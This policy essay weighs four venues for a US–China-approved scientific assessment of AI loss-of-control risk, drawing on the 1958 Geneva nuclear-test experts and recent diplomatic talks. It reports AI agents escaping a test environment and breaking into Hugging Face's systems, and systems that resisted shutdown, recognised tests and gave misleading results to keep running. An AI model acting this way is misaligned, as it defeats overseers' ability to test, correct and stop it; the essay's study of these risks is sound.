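# Venues for a US–China-Approved AI Risk Assessment: Bilateral Expert Group, UN Scientific Panel, International AI Safety Report or Parallel National Reviews

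## What a government-approved AI risk assessment is, and the four places it could be made

A scientific assessment is a structured review of the existing evidence on a question, written by experts for decision-makers. The experts judge how strong the published research is and set out where experts in the field agree and disagree. They don't run new experiments or recommend policies. In climate science and biodiversity, government delegates meet at the end to agree on the wording of the main findings. The two most prominent international assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) have no such step.

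A US–China-approved assessment of AI risk would be a text whose findings both governments had agreed to. None appears in the public record as of early December 2026. People who want one are most interested in the risk of loss of control.

Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, one that works through many steps of a task without waiting for instructions. It differs from misuse, where a person tells the system to do harm and it complies.

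Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe the danger as AI becoming "too autonomous and too capable for humans to reliably oversee and correct". The three are American researchers and policy specialists who traveled to Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 to discuss this danger. Xiao Qian (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes a small real case in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. An OpenAI agent got out of its test and into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People contained it and regained control with help from an openly available Chinese model. An assessment would gather evidence on questions such as whether they could do the same with a more capable system.

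### What a government's signature adds

A government cannot easily dismiss a finding as outside opinion once its own delegates have read, argued over and signed it. If forty independent scientists conclude that humans could lose control of a certain kind of AI system, a government that finds this inconvenient can say it is only their opinion. If the government had approved that conclusion, it could still change its mind, and a new administration could disown the text, but either would have to explain what had changed in the evidence.

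The UN published its first AI assessment in July 2026. In the UN's announcement, its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called the realities the assessment describes "impossible to set aside". But no government had signed the assessment, so any government remains free to disregard it.

A second reason to involve officials is what Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap": companies, universities and specialist safety groups hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments hold the power to act in a crisis. An assessment that scientists write and governments approve would combine that knowledge with government authority.

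A joint assessment might also narrow the two sides' differences over AI risks and supply data that negotiators now lack. At a Brookings Institution discussion in October, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, cited both problems in rejecting arms control as a framework for AI at this stage, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He concluded that standards, principles and guidelines were a more realistic subject for talks. He did not propose a joint assessment.

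A government that signs an assessment's finding does not commit itself to a policy. At their meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed on one rule, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. These are positions on what people should do. An assessment would address a factual question underlying them, which is how reliably a human in charge of an AI system can stop it. A government could sign a finding on that question without changing its view of regulation, but it could also refuse to sign for fear that the finding would make regulation harder to resist.

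### The ladder of commitment

Governments can associate themselves with a scientific text in four ways, and the choice determines what they can later deny. The finding that some AI systems behave differently when they recognize a test can illustrate all four. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said at the same Brookings event that US and Chinese specialists could usefully compare notes on testing such systems.

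The lightest commitment a government can make is to nominate an expert to an author or advisory group. The International AI Safety Report, a review of general-purpose AI by independent scientists, works this way. For its 2026 edition, 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organization of mostly wealthy economies) each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the independent experts nonetheless "had full discretion over the report's content". A government with a nominee on the panel has therefore not endorsed the findings. If the experts write that some systems behave differently under test, for example, that government can still reject the finding.

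Endorsement means that a government publicly backs a finished report whose wording it did not negotiate. The White House would endorse the finding about tests if it issued a statement backing the published report that contained it. Endorsement takes little time and leaves the scientists' text unchanged. But it commits a government only loosely, because a government that has praised a long report in general terms can later say it never had that sentence in mind. Using a report commits a government to even less. Xiao suggests that the official US–China talks borrow the International AI Safety Report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. If the governments did this, they would be adopting the report's headings without accepting any of its findings.

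When governments accept a report, they agree that it is a fair account of the evidence without agreeing to each sentence. This definition comes from the procedures of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2018), under which accepted material has not been discussed line by line but "presents a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject matter". Washington and Beijing would accept a chapter on AI testing if both formally declared it fair and balanced, including its finding about tests, and left the wording to its authors. Either government could still dispute a detail, but it would contradict itself if it later called the chapter biased.

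Approval goes furthest, because government delegates agree to the wording of a text, line by line in the strictest form. American and Chinese officials would review the sentence about tests, and might argue over whether "some" should read "a few", whether "recognize" is too strong a word for what a machine does, and whether the evidence covers models from both countries. The wording they agreed on would be the position of both governments.

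Governments could not negotiate hundreds of pages this way, so the established bodies reserve line-by-line approval for the summary for policymakers, the short text at the front of an assessment. At IPBES, the UN-backed biodiversity platform, governments approve that summary line by line and only accept the chapters behind it. Apart from minor editing, the IPCC (2024) allows changes to accepted chapters only to make them consistent with the approved summary, so wording that delegates negotiated can still lead to edits in text that scientists wrote. Delegates have good reason to care about the summary. *The Politics of Approval* describes it as the IPCC's most circulated product and the approval stage as the last chance to shape it.

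### Four possible venues

In a bilateral expert group, scientists appointed by the two governments would write a single assessment together, and both governments would then approve its summary. No such group appears in the public record. The two governments do have the US–China AI Dialogue, intergovernmental talks that the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Both governments have also confirmed a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

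Some of the dialogue's agenda is close to scientific work. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods is still much less than jointly reporting what the tests found. In September, Xiao proposed a joint technical working group, which the governments had not yet created. The summit results listed in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) include no scientific body. Even for the incident channel, public statements had not identified who would staff it two days before the leaders met, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

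Unofficial contacts, which diplomats call Track II, have a longer history. These are talks between non-officials of two countries, often with their governments' knowledge. R. David Edelman, an American participant in one such dialogue on AI and national security, discussed his seven years of experience with it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Participants can draft a text together, but they cannot sign it for their governments.

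The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information center in Washington. The members came from a list that the Secretary-General recommended, according to the United Nations. They serve in a personal capacity (UN News, 2026), so they do not speak for any government, including their own. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists.

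Governments receive the UN Panel's reports but do not approve them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, contrasts this with the climate and biodiversity bodies, where governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries. The states that negotiated the UN Panel broadly agreed to shield it from big technology companies, but they disagreed about how far to keep governments out. Oweke recalls that the developing countries' bloc wanted governments to have a limited channel for giving administrative and governance guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. The richer countries of the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. Washington and Beijing could not approve anything the Panel produces unless a procedure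 for doing so were added.

Experts also have the last word on the text of the International AI Safety Report. The nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the report, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, the latest with contributions from more than 100 experts. Using the report as the venue would mean adding a stage after the experts finish, in which government delegates go through the summary. That session would be very different if it included every country with a nominee on the report's advisory panel rather than only the US and China.

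The fourth venue, parallel national reviews, would need no joint body. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine would study an agreed set of questions, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering would study the same ones. The American academies are private institutions that advise the government, while the two Chinese academies are state bodies. Each side would write its own report, and the governments could then compare the two and approve a short statement of the findings that match. No matched pair of studies on AI risk appears in the public record, though one could be in preparation and not yet announced. Xiao's account of where Chinese and American specialists now meet covers Track II talks and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, but includes no academy project.

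### Four tests that pull against each other

The choice among these venues depends on four criteria. The first is willingness to join, meaning whether each government would name experts and later send delegates with the authority to sign. The second is the strength of the findings, meaning whether a minister who read them would learn anything definite about the risk. The third is speed, because AI changes within months and a slow assessment would describe systems that people had stopped using. The fourth is legitimacy, meaning whether scientists, and people in countries that had no part in writing the assessment, would believe it.

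Oweke writes that too much government involvement can damage an assessment's scientific credibility, but that policymakers may ignore findings from scientists who work in complete isolation from governments. The bodies that have balanced government involvement with scientific independence work more slowly as a result. He puts the assessment cycle at six to seven years for the climate panel and three years for the biodiversity platform.

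With only two governments involved, each would hold a veto. This may persuade a wary government to take part, since it could strike out any sentence it dislikes, but each deletion would leave the assessment with less content. A few authors writing a few pages can finish quickly, but fewer people will have checked the work. The UN Panel, for example, can issue short thematic briefs between its annual reports, but Oweke notes that these go through a lower level of scientific scrutiny.

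Including more countries gives more of the world a reason to trust the text, but it also adds delegations that can delay it. The United States and China might move faster on their own, but everyone else would then have to trust the two leading AI powers about a danger that their own companies may create. Scientists may also trust a text less once any government has edited it.

Together, these pressures could make the finding about tests too vague to be useful. Delegates in a hurry might settle on "test results may not always reflect behavior in use". Both governments could sign that quickly, but readers could not tell from it whether to worry.

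## The case for a bilateral expert group

A bilateral expert group would need agreement from only two governments, and companies in those two countries build the strongest AI models. In a larger body, a delegation from a country with no advanced AI company could hold up a sentence about how such companies test their systems. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), a newsletter's survey of Chinese expert opinion, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argued in May 2026 that only China and the United States had the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries toward effective AI governance. The institute, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, also warned that loss of control over AI could cause security problems in fields from nuclear weapons to finance.

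Two governments could also exchange evidence that neither would give to a body with dozens of members. Some of the most relevant test results are secret. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons security has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024, to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The agency and the company have also built a safeguard against requests for such help, and they are sharing the method with other developers. The US could similarly tell China how it tests a model without sharing the most sensitive results.

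The least certain part of the case is whether the two governments would share their test results. In June 2026 administration officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main group of AI testers, to pause publication of its model evaluations. An executive order the same month set up a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. A government that withholds such results from its own public will hesitate to send them to Beijing. Results on loss of control might be easier to share, because a report that an AI agent hid its actions from a monitor is less useful to a hacker than a list of the software flaws it found. But Asia Society expects the talks to begin with cybersecurity and biological misuse, where the two governments have the most to hide, and to reach loss of control only "in the most optimistic scenario".

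The third advantage advocates cite is that officials from the two countries already meet. The size of this advantage depends on what those meetings have produced.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first US–China intergovernmental talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes the poor result to the Americans sending technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so that the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society describes both delegations as generalists without technical capacity or authority over advanced models, and gives this as the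 main reason the channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. The two accounts disagree about the American delegation's expertise, but both describe a Chinese delegation without technical experts.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping followed up on the Geneva talks in Lima later that year, affirming that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risk until 2026.

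Trump's visit to Beijing on May 13–15, 2026, ended that gap. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details of its scope. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower purpose of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. He expected talks to start within four to eight weeks.

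The AI talks started after about four months. On September 20, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng opened a round of economic talks in Manhattan, joined by US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). China's commerce ministry later said the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" during this round, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He therefore lead the only AI talks that either government has made public since Geneva.

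Xi's state visit to Washington followed on September 23–25. The two governments then published slightly different accounts of what the leaders had agreed on AI. In the Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agree to establish an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for AI incidents. The White House version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), puts the next exchange "by November 2026" and refers throughout to "super intelligence". According to CBS News, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text keeps the ordinary term. These differences are harmless here, but a finding in an assessment can depend on a single adverb, so the two governments would need to sign the same sentence in both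 languages.

The incident channel is the part of the deal most relevant to loss of control. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models, but by mid-November neither government had said what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes. The channel could also supply evidence. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that governments without a reporting system cannot build the record of cases they need to learn how the risk is changing.

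The same post, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), cited a person close to the Chinese negotiating team, who said that time had been short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The first possible topic it listed was a common way to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behavior count as a serious loss of control. Scientists would have to settle that question before they could assess how likely such behavior is.

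The AI result Bessent reported from the Shenzhen meeting on November 19 was the rule about humans in military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week later, neither government had explained how the rule would work in practice.

As of early December, neither government has publicly confirmed that the November exchange took place. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") still described it as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it. But the state-run China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported the September session within about a day, so the lack of a similar announcement makes a full November session less likely.

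There is no public evidence that scientists have attended either. The published accounts of the September talks name economic officials and give no full list of delegates. On October 8, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred him to "the competent Chinese authorities", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* ("When will the US–China AI dialogue hold its first meeting?"). A group of scientists could therefore report to the existing channel, but nothing yet shows that the channel can bring such a group together.

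### Three designs for the talks

Several American researchers have published plans for making the dialogue more substantial. The plans cover only talks, so an assessment would be an addition to any of them. They differ on who should take part and what the talks should produce, and both questions matter for a group of scientists writing an assessment.

Godek and Elmgren propose the most formal structure in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Their plan would create a standing body with a coordinating group and subgroups. Technical officials would sit in the subgroups with people from industry and cybersecurity, on both the civilian and the military side. The body would agree on definitions and categories of AI risk, exchange information routinely, set rules for notifying each other of incidents,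 and review incidents together afterward. The first and last of these tasks come close to assessment. If American and Chinese specialists had reconstructed an incident together, they would already share an account of the facts when they began to write about it.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, propose a looser arrangement. Technical experts from government agencies would meet often and show each other how they test models and reduce risks, with senior officials present to give the meetings weight. The two sides would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander reject shared norms and anything resembling arms control as goals, and they would keep chip export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They suggest starting with cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and reliability failures that could damage critical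 infrastructure. They don't list loss of control, but they would also let the experts discuss techniques for keeping models inside safe environments, and an assessment of loss of control would need evidence on those techniques.

MacCarthy and Schonander's rule against bargaining would suit scientists who are comparing evidence. It would be harder to keep if officials had to approve the text, because negotiating the wording of a finding is bargaining, even if tariffs never come up. They also allow for "mutual understandings" that stop short of formal commitments, and cite the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model. Each government already held that view for its own reasons, so the two governments only had to negotiate when and where to announce it. A bilateral group could do the same with findings its members agree on from the start, but officials would still have to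 negotiate the wording of disputed ones.

According to Asia Society, the gap Xiao describes between expertise and authority also exists within each government. CAISI's testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI are voluntary, and it cannot block a release. In China, ministries, security services and a newer network of AI safety institutions all have a stake, but none has a clear mandate to judge the risks of the most advanced models. Asia Society therefore expects a layered arrangement to develop over one to two years or more, in which expert bodies exchange evaluations while diplomatic and national security officials oversee them and agree on small confidence-building measures.

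An assessment group would fit best as another subgroup in Godek and Elmgren's structure, working under the Brookings rule against trading concessions. Asia Society's layers suggest that politicians should set the questions at the beginning and approve the answers at the end.

### How the group could write an assessment

Neither government has published a procedure for such an assessment. One workable procedure would start with a mandate of about a page, signed by Bessent and He. It would list a few questions, set a deadline and list the topics it excludes. A suitable question might be how reliably people can stop an AI agent that has escaped its test environment. The mandate would also have to define the subject in both languages. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so if a mandate on "AI safety" were loosely translated, half the group could end up studying accidents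 while the other half studied hacking.

Each government would then appoint the same number of scientists, perhaps eight, and one of two co-chairs. Equal numbers matter because the governments disagree about whose ideas should prevail. Bessent said in May that he doubted the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI. He also said Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the resulting standards and then spread them worldwide (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote the same month that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments that the United States had defined alone (*China-US launch AI dialogue*). If the Americans arrived with a finished list of risks and asked the Chinese scientists to comment on it, Beijing would have reason to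 refuse the result.

Finding acceptable people could be difficult even within one government. According to Asia Society, the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, in April, four days into the job, because he had worked at Anthropic. Many of the people who know most about advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. The group could hear company scientists as witnesses and leave the writing to university and government researchers, though it would lose some expertise.

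The rules of evidence would determine whether the group's American and Chinese members could check each other's work, which at present they could not do equally. MacCarthy and Schonander write that almost all Chinese models are open source, so American members could download and test them. Chinese members could not do the same with the strongest American models. In June the US government used export controls to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, and in mid-July it still restricted the more capable one, Mythos 5, to approved US users. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, calls the idea of giving Chinese institutions access to the latest American models "politically radioactive" in Washington.

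The group could partly solve this problem by agreeing on a single set of tests. Both sides would run the tests on openly available models and compare results until they understood any differences. American government testers would then run the same tests on the closed models and share the results, with enough of the underlying records for the Chinese members to judge them. The Chinese members would still have to take some results on trust, so the assessment should identify every finding that rests on results only one side could check.

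One American and one Chinese scientist could write each chapter together, in English and Chinese from the start. Outside reviewers would read the draft, and the authors would answer their comments in writing. The co-chairs would then condense the findings into a summary of a few pages.

Delegates from the two governments would go through that summary sentence by sentence, with the authors in the room. Suppose the draft finding was "people can reliably stop an escaped agent that runs on one company's computers". A delegate could ask for "usually" instead of "reliably", and the authors would say whether the test results supported the change. If not, the authors' objection would be recorded, and the delegates could accept the original sentence or declare a disagreement.

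If the two sides declare a disagreement over a finding, the group could still publish the text by printing both versions of the sentence side by side, with the reason for the split and a description of the experiment that might settle it. For example, both sides might accept the finding for agents on one company's computers, but only the American members might think it holds for agents that have copied themselves to servers abroad. A minister could still learn something from that. But delegates may find it easier to record a split than to argue, and send home a summary made up of paired statements. A limit on the number of recorded splits might help, though a government determined to avoid a conclusion could get around it.

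### The Geneva experts of 1958

The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar in 1958. They were considering a ban on nuclear tests, but neither would stop testing without some assurance that it could catch the other cheating. So they asked scientists a narrow technical question, whether a monitoring network could detect a secret test. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva for just over seven weeks, from July 1 to August 21. British, French and Canadian experts sat with the Americans, and Polish, Czechoslovak and Romanian experts sat with the Soviets.

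The experts reviewed the physical traces an explosion leaves, including sound waves, radioactive debris, radio signals and ground tremors, and worked out how far away instruments could detect each. Underground explosions were the hardest problem, because their tremors can resemble those of small earthquakes. The Americans initially favored about 650 monitoring posts, and the Soviets favored 100 to 110. With British help they settled on 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. The experts judged that this network would have a good chance of detecting explosions in the air as small as about one kiloton, and of identifying most underground explosions of five kilotons or more. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) Both sides agreed to a single report that called such a system technically feasible.

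Governments acted on the scientific text almost at once. The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower announced that he was ready to negotiate a test ban and to suspend American tests for a year once talks began. The talks opened on October 31. This is encouraging for advocates of a bilateral group on AI, because two hostile governments got a common scientific text in less than two months and then used it.

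But the finding on underground explosions rested on very little data. The United States had carried out only one fully contained underground nuclear test of significant size, a 1.7-kiloton explosion called Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957. In October 1958, after the experts' meeting had ended, it set off several more underground explosions in Nevada. These produced weaker tremors than the experts had expected for their size, so an explosion had to be larger to be distinguished from an earthquake. The United States calculated that explosions would have to be about 20 kilotons, rather than five, for the network to perform as the experts had promised.

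The United States presented the new data at the test-ban talks in January 1959. This looked suspicious to the Soviet side, because one party to an agreed finding had run its own experiments and now said the finding was wrong, and the correction supported that party's demand for more inspections. Moscow refused for most of the year to reopen the question. That summer the two sides did agree on a report about detecting high-altitude explosions, where neither had a published position to defend. A technical working group took up the underground data in late November. After more than three weeks, its members agreed on some improvements to the instruments but not on what the American data meant. They issued separate statements, and Eisenhower publicly complained of "politically guided" Soviet experts. The test ban that the two countries signed with Britain in 1963 did not cover underground explosions.

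A bilateral AI group would face the same difficulty more often. Only the measurements of earthquakes changed between 1958 and 1959, but AI systems themselves change, so a finding about how well people can contain one generation of agents may be wrong for the next. Much of the new evidence would again come from one side, because Chinese scientists cannot test American companies' closed models. If CAISI reported six months after the signing that a new American model had defeated a containment method the group had called reliable, Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether the report was meant to justify tighter controls on China.

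The Geneva experts had no agreed way to revise their report, but an AI group could write a revision procedure into its mandate. The group would date each finding and name the models it covered. Either side could submit new results at any time, and the other would have a fixed period to repeat the tests or, if it could not, to inspect the records. The group would then issue a short update. Governments could still reject bad news, but officials would expect corrections and have less reason to see them as hostile.

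The 1958 report also left open who would staff the monitoring posts and when inspectors could visit a suspicious site. Diplomats then argued over those questions for years. Leaving them open probably helped the scientists agree, and an AI group would be wise to leave out policy for the same reason. Its members should still expect governments to read every sentence for its policy implications.

### If the talks break off

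The most obvious objection to a bilateral group is that either government can quickly end it. The record of such dialogues is mixed. Godek and Elmgren write that precedent shows the two countries can sustain them, and take as their model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. But China canceled those meetings and suspended talks on climate change in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The climate talks resumed after about three months, but the maritime ones did not resume until April 2024. A change of president can also end a dialogue, even without a dispute between the two countries, as the end of the Geneva channel on AI showed.

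Political disputes are less likely to disrupt a group writing a single text than a permanent dialogue. The group needs cooperation only for as long as the work takes, and the 1958 experts needed seven weeks. If a dispute over Taiwan or chip exports interrupted the group halfway, the scientists on each side could continue with their own tests and chapters and combine them later. Only the approval would have to wait, because it requires officials from both governments. Once signed, a text can also outlast the people who negotiated it. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is still on the record, although the Geneva talks that came before it led to no second round. Updates would be harder to protect from disputes, which is a real drawback of relying on two governments. A long suspension would leave readers with an assessment of systems that companies had since replaced.

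Critics are only partly right that finance ministries run the dialogue. The US Treasury, under Scott Bessent, leads on the American side, but his counterpart He Lifeng is a vice premier responsible for the economy, and China's commerce ministry announced the first session. Critics are right, however, that both men came to AI through trade. Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to be stretched and notes that the Treasury is not traditionally a major player on AI. There is also a risk that negotiators would trade the wording of a scientific finding for a tariff cut.

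Even so, approval depends on political authority, and Bessent and He have more of it than the officials who met in Geneva in 2024. Bessent has Trump's confidence, and He can speak for China's government across several ministries. They would not have to understand the tests. In 1958 James Fisk, a physicist from Bell Laboratories, led the Western experts, and Eisenhower decided what to do with their report. Bessent and He could likewise sign the mandate, leave the scientists alone until there was a draft, and then send delegates to approve the summary.

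Moving the group out of the trade consultations, where the September session took place, would help, because a failed round on tariffs would no longer automatically cancel a meeting about AI agents. The next opportunity to make that change is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, but the future of their tariff truce may also be decided there.

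## The case for the UN scientific panel

The UN Panel already has members, a secretariat and a mandate from the General Assembly, while a bilateral group would have to start from nothing in the middle of a trade negotiation. The Panel's 40 experts come from every region and include two Americans and two Chinese. In 2026 they published two texts that deal with loss of control. Advocates of this venue can therefore argue that much of the work is done, because scientists from both countries have put their names to findings about the danger and the governments only have to decide how to endorse them.

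### How the Panel works

The Panel's rules are in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). About half of the four-page resolution covers the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society. The resolution passed without a vote on August 26, 2025, according to UN General Assembly records, so neither the United States nor China called for one. But the United States voted against appointing the Panel's members six months later, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts*.

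Under the resolution, Panel members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are barred. The Secretary-General finds candidates through an open call, and for the first Panel he chose from more than 2,600, according to the Inquirer. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so after they are appointed.

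The Panel's limit on members of the same nationality gives the United States and China two seats each, whereas a bilateral group would have to negotiate equal numbers. The American members are Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist who works on data mining, and Martha Palmer, a computational linguist. The Chinese members are Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and belongs to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and Haitao Song, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). None of the four is known mainly for research on loss of control. They hold four of the Panel's 40 seats, so its findings depend mostly on members from other countries.

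The Panel must submit one report a year to the Assembly and can add thematic briefs when it sees a need. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue, which alternates between Geneva and New York. Its co-chairs also update the Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year. The first of these sessions took place on June 19, 2026, twelve days before the first report came out. The European Union's delegate told the co-chairs that member states looked forward to reading the report (*EU Statement*, 2026). Governments could comment on the Panel's work at the session but were not reviewing a draft.

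The resolution does not provide for governments to approve a text, and it keeps the Panel out of military matters. The Panel's remit therefore excludes the rule, reportedly agreed by Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. A Panel assessment of loss of control would cover a company's agent that escaped from a test but not an autonomous weapon that stopped obeying orders.

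### The July report on loss of control

The UN panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers subjects from farming to child safety, and loss of control takes up a small part of its 58 pages. On that subject, it concludes that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking."

The argument starts with how much AI agents can now do alone. The Panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to stop people from shutting them down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognizing tests and could produce misleading results that favor their continued operation. A good test result is therefore weak evidence that people could control the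 system in use. The Panel adds that AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would leave less time to work out how to control the next generation of systems.

The Panel expresses its uncertainty in ordinary words, whereas the IPCC uses terms such as "high confidence" and defines what each one means. The Panel writes that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions. A minister could not tell from either phrase whether the danger is one in ten or one in ten thousand. The vagueness reflects real uncertainty, since nobody has the data to give a reliable number. But a government could sign the sentence about guarantees without conceding much, because few technologies have such guarantees.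 It would be harder for a government to sign the Panel's finding that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act.

Delegates could find weak points in the Panel's treatment of control. One statement that reliable methods of control remain underdeveloped cites only *Corrigibility*, a theoretical paper from 2015, which cannot show what engineers can do in 2026. The Panel is mandated to record scientific disagreement, but its passages on control do not describe the views of researchers who think the danger is exaggerated. The Panel also lists jobs, the environment and biological weapons as examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, but it does not list loss of control. The members may have been confident in their conclusions about it, or the list may just be incomplete.

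The report also does not show how far the four American and Chinese members agree with any particular sentence. The Panel describes the report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect every member to endorse every point. If Wang or Palmer had doubts about the passage on shutdown, readers would not know. So neither government could treat its nationals' names on the report as proof that they would defend each finding.

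The center for global AI governance at China's Fudan University praised the report for its "unity and cohesion" and for listing its evidence gaps openly. It also called for more third-party testing and a unified way to report incidents. The center does not speak for the Chinese government, but its praise suggests that Chinese specialists would not reject a text just because most of its authors are foreign.

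### A definition without developers

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build the technology. Salvaggio notes that in 2019 the OECD described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped both phrases, and the European Union's AI Act restored the idea of design. The Panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio fears that policies based on this definition will blame the machine for a company's choices.

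Other parts of the report address some of this. The Panel writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and largely design the tests of their own models. Salvaggio himself quotes the Panel naming design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm. There is also a reason to describe what a system does separately from what its makers wanted, because loss of control is a danger precisely when the two differ.

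His objection matters more if governments will sign the text. A definition is short and easy to quote, and officials may copy it into laws without the chapters that explain who is responsible. If the two governments approved a finding that "AI agents can break safety instructions", they could also state who trained the agents and who gave them access to the internet. American officials might resist this, since the best-known example involves an American company.

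### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

That example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation left their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An OpenAI spokesperson called it "unprecedented" and promised a technical report (Fortune, 2026). The company published a 38-page report on August 26, after working with the security firm CrowdStrike and two outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research (MLex, *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Two independent research firms published technical reports the same day, but OpenAI had still not disclosed everything (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

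The Panel's first thematic brief was about the incident. The Panel released it in New York on September 21, the day after Bessent and He opened their economic talks there. There is no public sign that either delegation discussed the brief.

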